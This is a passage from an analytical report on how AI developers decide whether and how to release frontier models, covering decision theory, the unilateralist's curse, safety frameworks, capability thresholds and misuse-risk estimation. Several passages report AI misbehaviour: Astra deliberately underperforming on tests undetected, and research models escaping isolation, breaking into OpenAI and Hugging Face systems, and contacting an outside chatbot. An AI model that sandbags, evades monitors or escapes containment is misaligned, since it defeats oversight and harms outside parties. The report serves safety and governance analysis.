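Arce, Das and Ríos Insua (2025) extend this framework in *Supporting product launching decisions with adversarial risk analysis*. They describe the earlier work as a decision about how long to test, in a model with a single buyer, and add a choice of price, several rivals and 1,000 potential buyers. Their example uses ordinary software with a life cycle of 2,000 days. Testing costs 200 a day, and repairing a fault costs 1,000 before launch and 5,000 afterwards.

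On these costs alone, the company should test for all 2,000 days. With the example's average figures, even the last day of testing finds about 0.06 faults, which saves about 250 in later repairs and costs only 200. The company launches earlier only because buyers prefer products that arrive sooner. The best launch date therefore depends mainly on assumptions about buyers and rivals.

| Assumption | Best launch day |
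|---|---|
| Standard case, with two rivals | 283 |
| Buyers much less averse to risk | 2,000 |
| Buyers more averse to risk | 242 |
| Rivals who plan strategically | 263 |
| One of those rivals is aggressive, launching early and cheaply | As late as possible |
| Buyers can buy several products | 101 |

An aggressive rival makes the company slow down, contrary to what people usually expect from a race. The rival takes the buyers who want something early and cheap, so the company does better by offering higher quality later.

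The exact release date has little effect on expected profit in the standard case. Three methods of searching for the best plan gave days 283, 356 and 759, but their expected profits differed by only about 2%. A developer could therefore choose among these dates for other reasons, such as safety, with little loss of profit. The example counts what a fault costs the company in repairs and lost sales, but adds nothing for harm to people who never bought the product.

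### Patches, pivots and silence

Economists call the right, but not the obligation, to take a step later a real option. It is valuable because the holder can wait for news before deciding. Buhai (2025) uses this idea in *Real Option AI* to explain why AI companies release products in bursts separated by quiet periods. In the model, a company can make a cheap, reversible "patch", such as a small update, or a costly, less reversible "pivot", such as a new base model.

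The company's technical position and reputation drift at random. The company does nothing while they stay between two limits. It patches at the lower limit and pivots at the upper limit, and each action resets its position to a fixed level. Shopkeepers follow a similar rule when they let stock run down to one level and then order enough to reach another.

The company also controls how often it publishes information about performance and safety. In the model, it does best to pause publication briefly around major decisions and to announce these pauses, so that buyers do not treat them as bad news. A regulator might reasonably object, since safety information would stop arriving just before a major release, when the regulator most needs it.

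Although the model deals with reversibility, it does not help a developer decide whether to publish weights. One of its main results puts an upper limit on how far debt can distort a company's decisions. That limit depends on what it would cost a new owner to reverse the least reversible step, which has little to do with whether society could undo the harm from a release. Buhai's model also includes a buyer but no rival developer.

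*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers, rather than one, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do most of what people can do. In the model, safety improves with research time. The paper compares the payoffs of deploying first and second, but leaves the best deployment date to future research.

### When any developer can release

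Even with rivals added, one developer's diagram produces advice only for that developer. If several developers have equivalent models and each follows its model's advice, the combined result can be bad even if they all act sensibly and care only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

Suppose that releasing a certain model would be a mistake, and five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that at least one does so is

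1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 1 − 0.59 = 41%

With ten developers it would be 65%. In effect, the most optimistic developer makes the decision, just as an oil lease goes to the company that most overestimates its value. Their examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859. One release was enough, even though many others could have done the same and hadn't.

The running example shows how much this can cost. Suppose five developers have equivalent models, so that all five are safe or all five are dangerous. Each runs its own test and releases publicly if the result is clear, which is the best plan for a developer on its own. The payoffs now measure the effect on society and count once, however many developers release. A dangerous model gets out if any of the five tests misses the danger, which happens 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time instead of 20%. The expected value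 is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.67 × 100 ≈ 2.3

A single developer following this plan would get an expected value of 6.1. Five developers following it would get less than the 2.6 they would get by skipping the tests and giving only limited access. The tests themselves don't cause this loss, because if the five shared their results and released only when most were clear, the expected value would be about 8.3.

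Developers who cannot share test results can still learn from seeing that others have not released. Suppose one developer gets a clear test result but knows that the other four have finished testing and have not released. If they were following the same plan, all four tests must have flagged the model. The probability of danger is then about 99%, compared with 2.4% based on the developer's own result alone. The inference is weaker if the others may have held back for commercial reasons.

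Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, whether by sharing evidence, adjusting their own estimates or deferring to others. A sole decider should act if the estimated benefit is above zero. In their worked example, where the errors in people's estimates are typically as large as the true differences between projects, two deciders should each require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations before acting, and four should each require at least 1.

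The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse, when any one party can block a project. If five reviewers can each veto a release and each independently objects to 10% of safe models, together they will block about 41% of safe models. Requiring every developer or government to agree would therefore replace the error of releasing unsafe models with the error of blocking safe ones.

These calculations assume that developers' errors are independent. Developers that use the same tests tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors were identical, the chance of a wrongful release would stay at 10% however many developers there were. Shared errors therefore make the unilateralist's curse less severe, though agreement between developers also becomes less informative.

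Another objection is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, points out that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. People who ignored a cautious majority have often done a lot of good. This is a fair reason not to apply the principle to everything, but it is less persuasive for an irreversible release, because societies could correct many of their earlier mistakes.

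| Model | Who decides | Options | Can the decider undo a release? | Rival developers | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landolt and colleagues | One developer | Length of defenders' head start, or an embargo | No | None | Give defenders a head start |
| Commey | A planner, on a developer's behalf | Controlled access, a head start, or two kinds of open weights | Only under controlled access | Only as a source of substitutes | Depends on the ranges of the inputs |
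| Soyer and colleagues, extended by Arce and colleagues | One developer | How long to test; the extension adds price | No, but it can repair faults | Yes | From day 101 to day 2,000 in the extension |
| Buhai | One developer | Wait, patch or pivot | Patches easily, pivots less so | None | Wait until a limit, then act |
| Bostrom and colleagues | Several parties, each alone | Act or hold back | Often not | Yes, with the same aims | Require stronger evidence before acting alone |

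These decision models give different advice about what a developer should do when a rival has a similar AI model. If the rival is likely to publish its model, withholding is less useful in Commey's analysis, because attackers will soon have a substitute. If the rival is about to launch something cheap and hurried, the developer should take longer according to Arce and colleagues' model. If the rival has tested its model and decided not to release it, the unilateralist's curse is a reason for the developer to hold back too. A diagram with a single node for "rival has a similar model" cannot distinguish these cases, so an analyst needs to ask what the rival knows and is likely to do.

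## How developers decide in practice

Developers of the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, and system cards, which report the test results for one model. They do not publish influence diagrams or expected values for their releases. Outsiders can use the frameworks and cards to reconstruct much of the frame behind a release: the options the developer considered, the baseline it used, and the evidence that could have changed its choice.

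In risk management, the stage that settles these matters is called risk planning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes it as determining which impacts get attention, whom the organisation consults and how much risk it will accept. The paper adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems.

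### Releases from GPT-2 to Mythos 5.2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories. It published only the smallest version because it feared people would use the largest for disinformation and spam. It published two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, two researchers at Brown University had released their own copy of the full-size model. OpenAI was learning by deployment, but only about versions that wrote less convincingly than the one it still had to decide whether to release.

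OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss, in August 2025. Before the release, it retrained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks, as a malicious user with the weights might. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the retrained model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge in biology. Open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same.

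OpenAI concluded that the retrained model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk, though it might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models. A score above the threshold could have stopped the release, but OpenAI did not say how large an addition to existing capabilities would have done so. The comparison with its closed model is also less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI could monitor that model's users and block their requests.

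In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to publicly release Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Landolt and colleagues later used in their game. Instead, it gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Zhang cites this decision as a case in which crossing a high capability threshold meant no public release.

In November 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

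OpenAI had already done something similar with GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later with extra safeguards, and offers stronger cybersecurity capabilities to vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would also prevent some legitimate security work.

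| Release | Options | Main baseline | Evidence that could have changed the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Publish at once, in stages or not at all | Absolute, until others copied the model | Misuse of the smaller versions |
| gpt-oss | Publish the weights or not | OpenAI's own threshold, then other open models | A retrained version crossing the threshold |
| Mythos Preview | Public service, selected defenders or no release | Tools that attackers already had | Weaker hacking ability, or safeguards ready for the public |
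| GPT-6 Astra | Public service with safeguards, plus vetted access | OpenAI's previous model | Safeguards failing their tests |

The entries for Mythos Preview are partly inferred from what Anthropic did. None of these releases came with a public decision model that states probabilities and payoffs and calculates how the options compare.

The running example omits the option of releasing a safeguarded version to everyone and a fuller version to a few. Suppose the safeguards block four fifths of the harm but turn away some legitimate users, so this option is worth 8 if the model is safe and −20 if it is dangerous. Its expected value is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2, twice that of limited access. Adding this option reduces the value of the test for danger from 3.5 to 0.9, because the developer already does fairly well without the test. These results depend on the safeguards still blocking four fifths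 of the harm when skilled people try to get round them.

Most of the evidence OpenAI published for Astra compares it with the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. If customers give Astra twice as many tasks, the total amount of misbehaviour will be about the same, and a more capable model can do more damage each time.

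In the same overview, OpenAI disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. If a model did this unprompted, a test that found no danger would be much weaker evidence of safety.

### Harm from a model that nobody released

The running example gives holding a model back a payoff of zero, but an unreleased model can still do harm. In July 2026, an OpenAI model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

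Suppose that holding a dangerous model has an expected loss of 5 because the model might escape. Limited access then remains better than holding until the probability of danger reaches 44%, instead of 29%. The risk of escape therefore makes release look more attractive, but the better conclusion to draw from a break-in is that the frame starts too late. By the time a developer asks whether to release a finished model, it has already taken the risk of training and testing it, and it could have decided differently then.

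### Capability thresholds as a decision rule

OpenAI's rules partly allow for this. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Astra was the first model it placed at this level.

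Most large developers have adopted policies of this kind, especially since a 2024 summit of governments and companies in Seoul. The policies consist of if-then commitments, which require the developer to add specified protections if tests find that a model can do a specified dangerous thing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists other features that the policies share, including conditions for halting development and an intention to test models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities.

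A threshold has practical advantages over an expected-value calculation. The developer can set the threshold before it has a finished product it is eager to sell. Checking whether a model can complete certain tasks is also easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. And a threshold can prompt action before a model reaches it. In June 2025, OpenAI described the stronger safeguards and extra testing it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

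However, the rule leaves out the benefits of release. In the running example, public release is better than limited access if the probability of danger is below 6.25%. If the benefits of both options were twice as large, this break-even probability would rise to about 12%, but a capability threshold would stay the same.

It also measures what a model can do instead of how much harm would follow. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, contrast this with American aviation rules, which set a limit on risk. Failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Two AI models with the same capabilities can carry very different risks if one has better safeguards or if more criminals want to use it.

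The developer has to consider these differences when it decides whether it has "sufficiently minimised" a risk, so much of the decision comes after a model crosses the threshold. The threshold mainly determines when the developer has to discuss the risk. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

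Tests are also better at finding dangers than at ruling them out, as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately funded state programmes build weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible", as Zhang reports. If a developer expects every evaluation to end in "we cannot rule it out", and already knows what it will do in that case, the evaluation has no value as information for the release decision, though it may still help the developer design safeguards.

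Developers also choose their own thresholds. The Michael Dukakis Institute, an advocacy organisation, credits OpenAI with disclosing an unusual amount about Astra, including facts against its own interest. But the institute also points out that OpenAI both defined "Critical" and assessed the model, and that outsiders cannot compare the result with another developer's. OpenAI has also had to change its rules as its models improved. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considers its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

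### Absolute and marginal baselines

These thresholds concern what the model can do, regardless of what else is available. But a developer's response to crossing one may depend on its rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

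The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic itself would contribute little to the risk in such a case. A 2026 revision separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommended to the whole industry. Google DeepMind made a similar distinction in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, which presented some safeguards as recommendations for all developers because they would protect society only if everyone adopted them.

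| Developer | What triggers safeguards | How rivals enter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Absolute capability thresholds | It may relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without them |
| Anthropic | Absolute capability thresholds | It once had a similar clause, and now separates its own commitments from advice to the industry |
| Google DeepMind | Absolute capability thresholds | Some safeguards are recommendations that depend on wide adoption |

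A good argument for a marginal baseline is that a developer controls only the difference its own decision makes. If someone has already published the weights of an equally dangerous model, withholding another one protects hardly anybody and deprives everyone else of its benefits. The earlier arithmetic in the running example showed how strongly a marginal baseline can favour release. A developer that counted every harm involving its model, including harms that criminals would have caused with other tools, would withhold many useful products for no gain in safety.

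The *International AI Safety Report 2026* objects that many small increases can add up to an unacceptable total. Suppose the yearly risk of some disaster starts at 1%, and each new model raises the existing risk by a tenth. Every developer could call its own contribution small, but the yearly risk would be 2.6% after ten releases and about 11% after 25. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the comparison never shows the total increase. A developer that tested its model against gpt-oss today would start from a higher baseline than OpenAI did.

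Marginal reasoning can fail even without a long series of releases. Suppose two developers have equivalent dangerous models, and releasing one or both would do 100 units of harm in total. If each expects the other to release, each correctly calculates that its own release adds no harm. Both release, and society suffers 100 units of harm that they could have prevented by agreeing to hold back.

Marginal risk is also difficult to calculate, because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the release, and developers often lack a shared baseline. A government that wants to limit total risk therefore needs an absolute estimate as well as developers' marginal figures, which it cannot simply add up. No company has much reason to produce an absolute estimate on its own.

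The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI combines the two baselines. Tse and colleagues set "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, with "yellow lines" as early warnings, and weigh the benefits of openness against marginal risk. They argue that open-weight models need more cautious thresholds than closed ones because the developer cannot rely on safeguards after release. To set the extra margin, they consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. These factors describe risk more closely than a capability score does, but developers must still judge how much caution each one requires.

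### Release reviews and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes a more gradual procedure. A model moves from research to use by the company's staff, and then to release to outside users. Before each move, a safety review assesses the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence is not good enough.

An influence diagram would show this as three successive decisions instead of one, with an informational arrow from what the company learns at each stage to the next decision. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model's own behaviour. It then learns from how the model behaves in its employees' daily work, which is risky because the model can now reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. Good's theorem applies only to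 free information, so it does not guarantee that this stage is worthwhile.

On September 20, a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the job. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this will not help much if people again take hours to decide.

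OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already use them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

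If a safety case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, it can be only about 90% sure that all ten are true. To be 99% sure of all ten, it would need to be about 99.9% sure of each. In practice, the claims are unlikely to be independent, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how they depend on one another.

A safety case also differs from a decision analysis because it argues that one option, such as public release, is safe enough, without comparing it with the alternatives. The argument could succeed even if limited access would be better, or fail even if every alternative would be worse. To use safety cases in place of a comparison, developers would need to make one for each serious option, including holding the model back.

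OpenAI uses a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. This framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the *Preparedness Framework*. California's law covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. An analyst could therefore draw different value nodes for the same release depending on which document they used.

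### Estimating the harm from misuse

The nonprofit SaferAI has tried to estimate the harm that capability thresholds leave out. The method that Murray and colleagues set out in December 2025 has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario down into the quantities that determine its yearly damage.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who use little or no AI.
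4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing many possible values from the experts' ranges.

The basic formula is

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 12 attempts, 8% and $250,000, the expected damage nearly triples to $28.8 million, although no single figure rises by more than 60%. A developer that tested only whether its model made attacks more likely to succeed would miss much of the increase.

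*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable institutions. It represented each as a Bayesian network, an influence diagram with only chance nodes. An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, given that the attacker has completed the one before.

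The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine accepted. Even one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so the researchers used five AI personas running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other scenarios. The ransomware scenario allows a direct comparison between the experts' estimates and the AI estimates.

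| | Nine human experts | AI estimators |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of success at each step | Fairly similar answers | Within 6% of the humans on average, never more than 15% away |
| Number of attackers, attempts and damage | Widely spread | Up to 70% lower than the humans |
| Increase in total risk | Larger | Smaller, sometimes by a factor of more than ten |
| Effect of a more capable AI model | Risk always rises | Risk sometimes falls |
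| Uncertainty about extreme losses | Grows with AI capability | No clear pattern |

The AI estimators agreed closely on probabilities but reached very different figures for total risk, because the formula multiplies the differences in the other quantities. Some of their answers fell as the AI model became more capable, which is hard to defend because the researchers had told them that the more capable model could also do all the easier tasks. The estimators varied less than the human experts, perhaps because they were all instances of the same AI model.

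The human experts' estimates also had problems. One expert estimated a quantity at a third of its level without AI, apparently by overlooking that baseline. Some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, but others hardly widened theirs. Nobody knows the true figures, so the experts may all be wrong.

Of the individual quantities, the experts were most uncertain about the number of attackers, how often they would try and how much damage they would do, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Uncertainty also increased as the experts considered more capable AI. This matters for a developer planning its tests, because a laboratory can measure whether a model helps someone write an exploit, but not how many people will want to write one. However, no single quantity accounted for most of the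 uncertainty in total damage, so knowing one of them exactly would still leave the total uncertain.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two it reduced the damage, which is suspicious. The AI estimators thought that existing tools might get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the drop came from how they expressed uncertainty. The model calculates the mean of a quantity from its lowest plausible value a, its most likely value m and its highest plausible value b:

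mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the low, most likely and high estimates of damage without AI are 2, 10 and 198, giving a mean of 40. An estimator who thinks AI will increase the damage in a typical case raises the most likely value to 15 but narrows the range to between 5 and 25. The mean, and with it the modelled risk, falls to 15 because the new range leaves out the rare, very large losses. Murray and colleagues noticed this pattern in their results and advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

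Their networks also contain no decision node. The networks assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model, so an analyst cannot use them on their own to compare a safeguarded service with limited access or published weights. Their baseline is a world with almost no AI misuse, whereas a developer using a marginal baseline wants to know what its new model adds to existing ones. An analyst could adapt the networks for both purposes by adding a release decision and comparing two levels of AI capability.

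The estimates for current AI soon became outdated. In late 2025, the AI estimators thought existing models could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits against large infrastructure, but OpenAI released Astra less than a year later.

### Questions that a workshop left open

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) discusses what AI risk models still lack, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The experts did not agree on which type of diagram suits which risk. The candidates included fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams. If two teams use different types, their results are also hard to compare.

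They also worried about how the parts of a model depend on each other. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has 45. Most current models assume the quantities are independent, although an AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If all five depend on the same underlying ability, it could succeed 50% of the time. SaferAI's networks account for some of this dependence by using estimates of each step's chance of success given that the previous step succeeded.

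Adding arrows would represent these connections better, but each arrow requires more numbers. If a yes-or-no event depends on eight others, someone has to supply 256 probabilities. The experts doubted that the available evidence justified very detailed models, which can look more accurate than they are. Simpler models leave out more, and a model that covers only selected scenarios probably gives a lower bound on total risk. Developers can use a lower bound to show that a release is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough.

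Most of the models also describe a fixed attack against a fixed defence, but in reality both sides adapt. The National Research Council's committee had made the same objection to the bioterrorism assessment. Standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, so a modeller has to represent each round of adaptation separately or use another method.

Validation may be the hardest problem. An insurer can check a flood model against past floods, but the AI catastrophes that concern these modellers have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, sources disagree about how much damage they do. Attackers who use no AI are also becoming hard to find, so the baseline in SaferAI's third step may soon be impossible to observe.

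Jackson and colleagues suggest validating models in parts. Researchers already run uplift studies, in which some volunteers attempt a task with an AI system's help and others without it. Modellers could use the results to test one estimate in a network, such as how much AI helps a novice break into a computer, but not the number of attackers or the structure that connects the estimates. They can also check whether a result is stable when the inputs change, though stability does not show that the model is correct.

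Workshop participants were interested in using AI models to estimate dangers because few experts understand both AI and a particular danger. They also worried that this could be circular, since a model would be assessing systems much like itself. Future models might recognise what the estimates were for and bias them. Checking the estimates against human judgement has limited value because human experts also disagree with one another.

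The experts thought agreement between models about which safeguards work best might matter more than agreement about the amount of damage. This is reasonable for choosing between safeguards, but less helpful for deciding whether to release an AI system at all, as the earlier example of three teams with different harm estimates showed.

### What the public record leaves out

Public documents describe the procedure for release decisions better than they explain how a particular decision was made. Outsiders know that OpenAI's leaders can reject their advisers' recommendations, but not how often they do so or why. They can see which option the company chose and sometimes the evidence for it, but rarely the options it rejected or how much weight its leaders gave to revenue and rivals' upcoming launches.

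OpenAI released Astra only two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical threshold. The company had been collecting evidence for several weeks, so the decision was not necessarily hasty. But we cannot tell from the dates whether a bad result in the last week would have stopped the launch, or whether OpenAI had already decided to release the model and was only choosing its safeguards.

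Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker. But participants in the 2026 workshop thought the structure of a risk model is often more useful to outsiders than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive. A developer could publish its list of options, its baseline and the test results that would have made it hold the model back, without explaining how to carry out an attack.

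A developer that publishes no decision model may still have made one. It could calculate expected values privately and publish only its conclusions. It could also decide in a meeting and have staff write the justification afterwards, and the published documents might look much the same in either case.

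## Ways to keep guidance sound when the model's structure is in doubt

A developer that builds a decision model will be unsure about parts of the model's structure as well as its numbers. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) compares ways of handling uncertainty in energy planning. It notes the criticism that even global sensitivity analysis, which varies many inputs at once, does not truly explore structural uncertainty.

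An analyst can instead treat a disputed assumption as an uncertain event, run several models, choose by a rule that needs no probabilities, or search for the conditions under which a plan fails. The baseline in the running example is a good assumption to test with these methods, since changing it reversed the advice.

### Making the baseline an uncertain event

Suppose the developer does not know whether attackers have substitutes for its model. If they do, nine tenths of the harm from a release would happen anyway; otherwise, all of it is new. The developer adds a chance node, Substitutes, to its diagram, with an arrow to Payoff. The expected values without a test are the ones calculated earlier for the two baselines.

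| Option | No substitutes | Substitutes | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | −1 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Limited access | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.05 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If q is the probability of substitutes, public release is worth −1 + 9q and limited access is worth 2.6 + 0.9q. These are equal when 8.1q = 3.6, so public release is better when q is above 44%. The developer can therefore choose between them by judging whether q is above or below 44%, without deciding which baseline is right.

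At even odds, the developer would release publicly, with an expected value of 3.5. Learning first whether substitutes exist would raise that to 0.5 × 2.6 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.3, a gain of 1.8. Testing for danger instead would raise it to 0.5 × 6.1 + 0.5 × 7.9 = 7.0, a larger gain of 3.5, because the developer would release after a clear result and hold after a flag.

The values of these two pieces of information cannot simply be added together. A developer with both would expect 7.14, only 0.14 more than with the test alone. If the test does not flag the model, public release is best whether or not substitutes exist, so the baseline matters only when the test does flag it. A developer that will run the test anyway should therefore spend little on settling the baseline.

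The probability q is the weak point. The experiments on equal shares suggest that experts who see two possibilities will tend towards 50% for each, which here is just enough to favour public release. If the questionnaire split "no substitutes" into two versions, their estimate for substitutes might move towards a third, and the advice would change to limited access.

The new node is also drawn as if the developer's choice did not affect whether substitutes exist. If rivals would publish their models only because this developer had published first, the diagram needs an arrow from Release to Substitutes. Part of the dispute may also not be factual, in which case no observation will settle it. Two people can agree that a rival would have caused the same harm and still disagree about whether that excuses the developer.

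### Running several models

The developer can also keep the two baselines as separate models and compare their advice, as epidemiologists did with their independent models. Where the models agree, the developer doesn't need to assign a probability to either one. Here both recommend public release after a clear test result, but they disagree when the test raises a flag or when no test is run.

Averaging the two models would bring back the even odds. Their agreement about clear results also covers only the factors they both include. Neither includes AI models that pass the test and become dangerous later. Accounting for those AI models made limited access the better choice after a clear result when all the harm was new.

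In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Robert Lempert of the research organisation RAND argues for "model pluralism" in policy analysis and for solutions that experts develop with the people affected. Developers do not yet have a good collection of models to draw on. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, an online essay, describes existing AI scenario models as much more illustrative than comprehensive.

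### Choosing by the worst case or the largest regret

If people can't agree on probabilities, the developer can use the worst-case rule. In the table above, the lowest values are −1 for public release, 2.6 for limited access and 0 for holding, so a developer following the rule would choose limited access.

But zero means something different in each column, because it is set at whatever happens if the developer holds its model back. With substitutes, holding back still leaves 90 of the 100 units of harm whenever the model is dangerous, or 9 units on average. To measure both columns from a common zero, a world with none of this harm, the analyst has to subtract 9 from each entry in the substitutes column. Public release then scores 8 − 9 = −1, limited access 3.5 − 9 = −5.5, and holding back −9. The worst-case rule now picks public release, although only the choice of zero has changed.

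The minimax regret rule, which goes back to a 1951 paper by Leonard Savage, avoids this problem. The regret of an option is the gap between its value and that of the best option in the same circumstances, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Without substitutes, limited access is best, so public release has a regret of 2.6 − (−1) = 3.6 and holding has 2.6. With substitutes, public release is best, so limited access has a regret of 8 − 3.5 = 4.5 and holding has 8. The rule therefore picks public release, whose largest regret is 3.6.

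| Option | Worst value, separate zeros | Worst value, common zero | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | −1 | −1 | 3.6 |
| Limited access | 2.6 | −5.5 | 4.5 |
| Hold | 0 | −9 | 8 |

Public release has the smallest maximum regret whichever zero is used, because subtracting 9 from a whole column leaves the gaps within it unchanged. However, regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the developer adds a safeguarded service, which blocks four fifths of the harm and is worth 5.2 without substitutes and 7.0 with them. The maximum regret of public release rises to 6.2, because it is now compared with a better option, while that of limited access stays at 4.5. Limited access now ranks above public release, even though the values of both are unchanged.

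The safeguarded service has a largest regret of 1.0. It also has the highest expected value at even odds, 6.1, and public release beats it only if the chance of substitutes is above 86%. Finding this option helped the developer more than choosing between the rules would have. However, public release still ranks first under the worst-case rule with a common zero, because its worst case is −1 and the safeguarded service's is −2.

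Both rules are also sensitive to the list of circumstances. One of the three teams thought earlier that all the harm is new and ten times larger. If that possibility is added to the list for the three original options, public release is worth −91 under it, limited access −6.4 and holding 0. The regret rule then switches to limited access, and the worst-case rule with separate zeros switches to holding. Both switch however unlikely the new possibility is, because neither rule uses probabilities. A robust rule therefore removes one judgement but makes the advice depend more on others, such as which possibilities to list.

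### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, a method developed by researchers at RAND. The analyst starts with a proposed plan instead of the usual forecast. A computer runs the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and a statistical search then looks for the conditions that distinguish the runs where the plan fails from those where it succeeds. Decision makers use those conditions to improve the plan, and the analyst tests it again.

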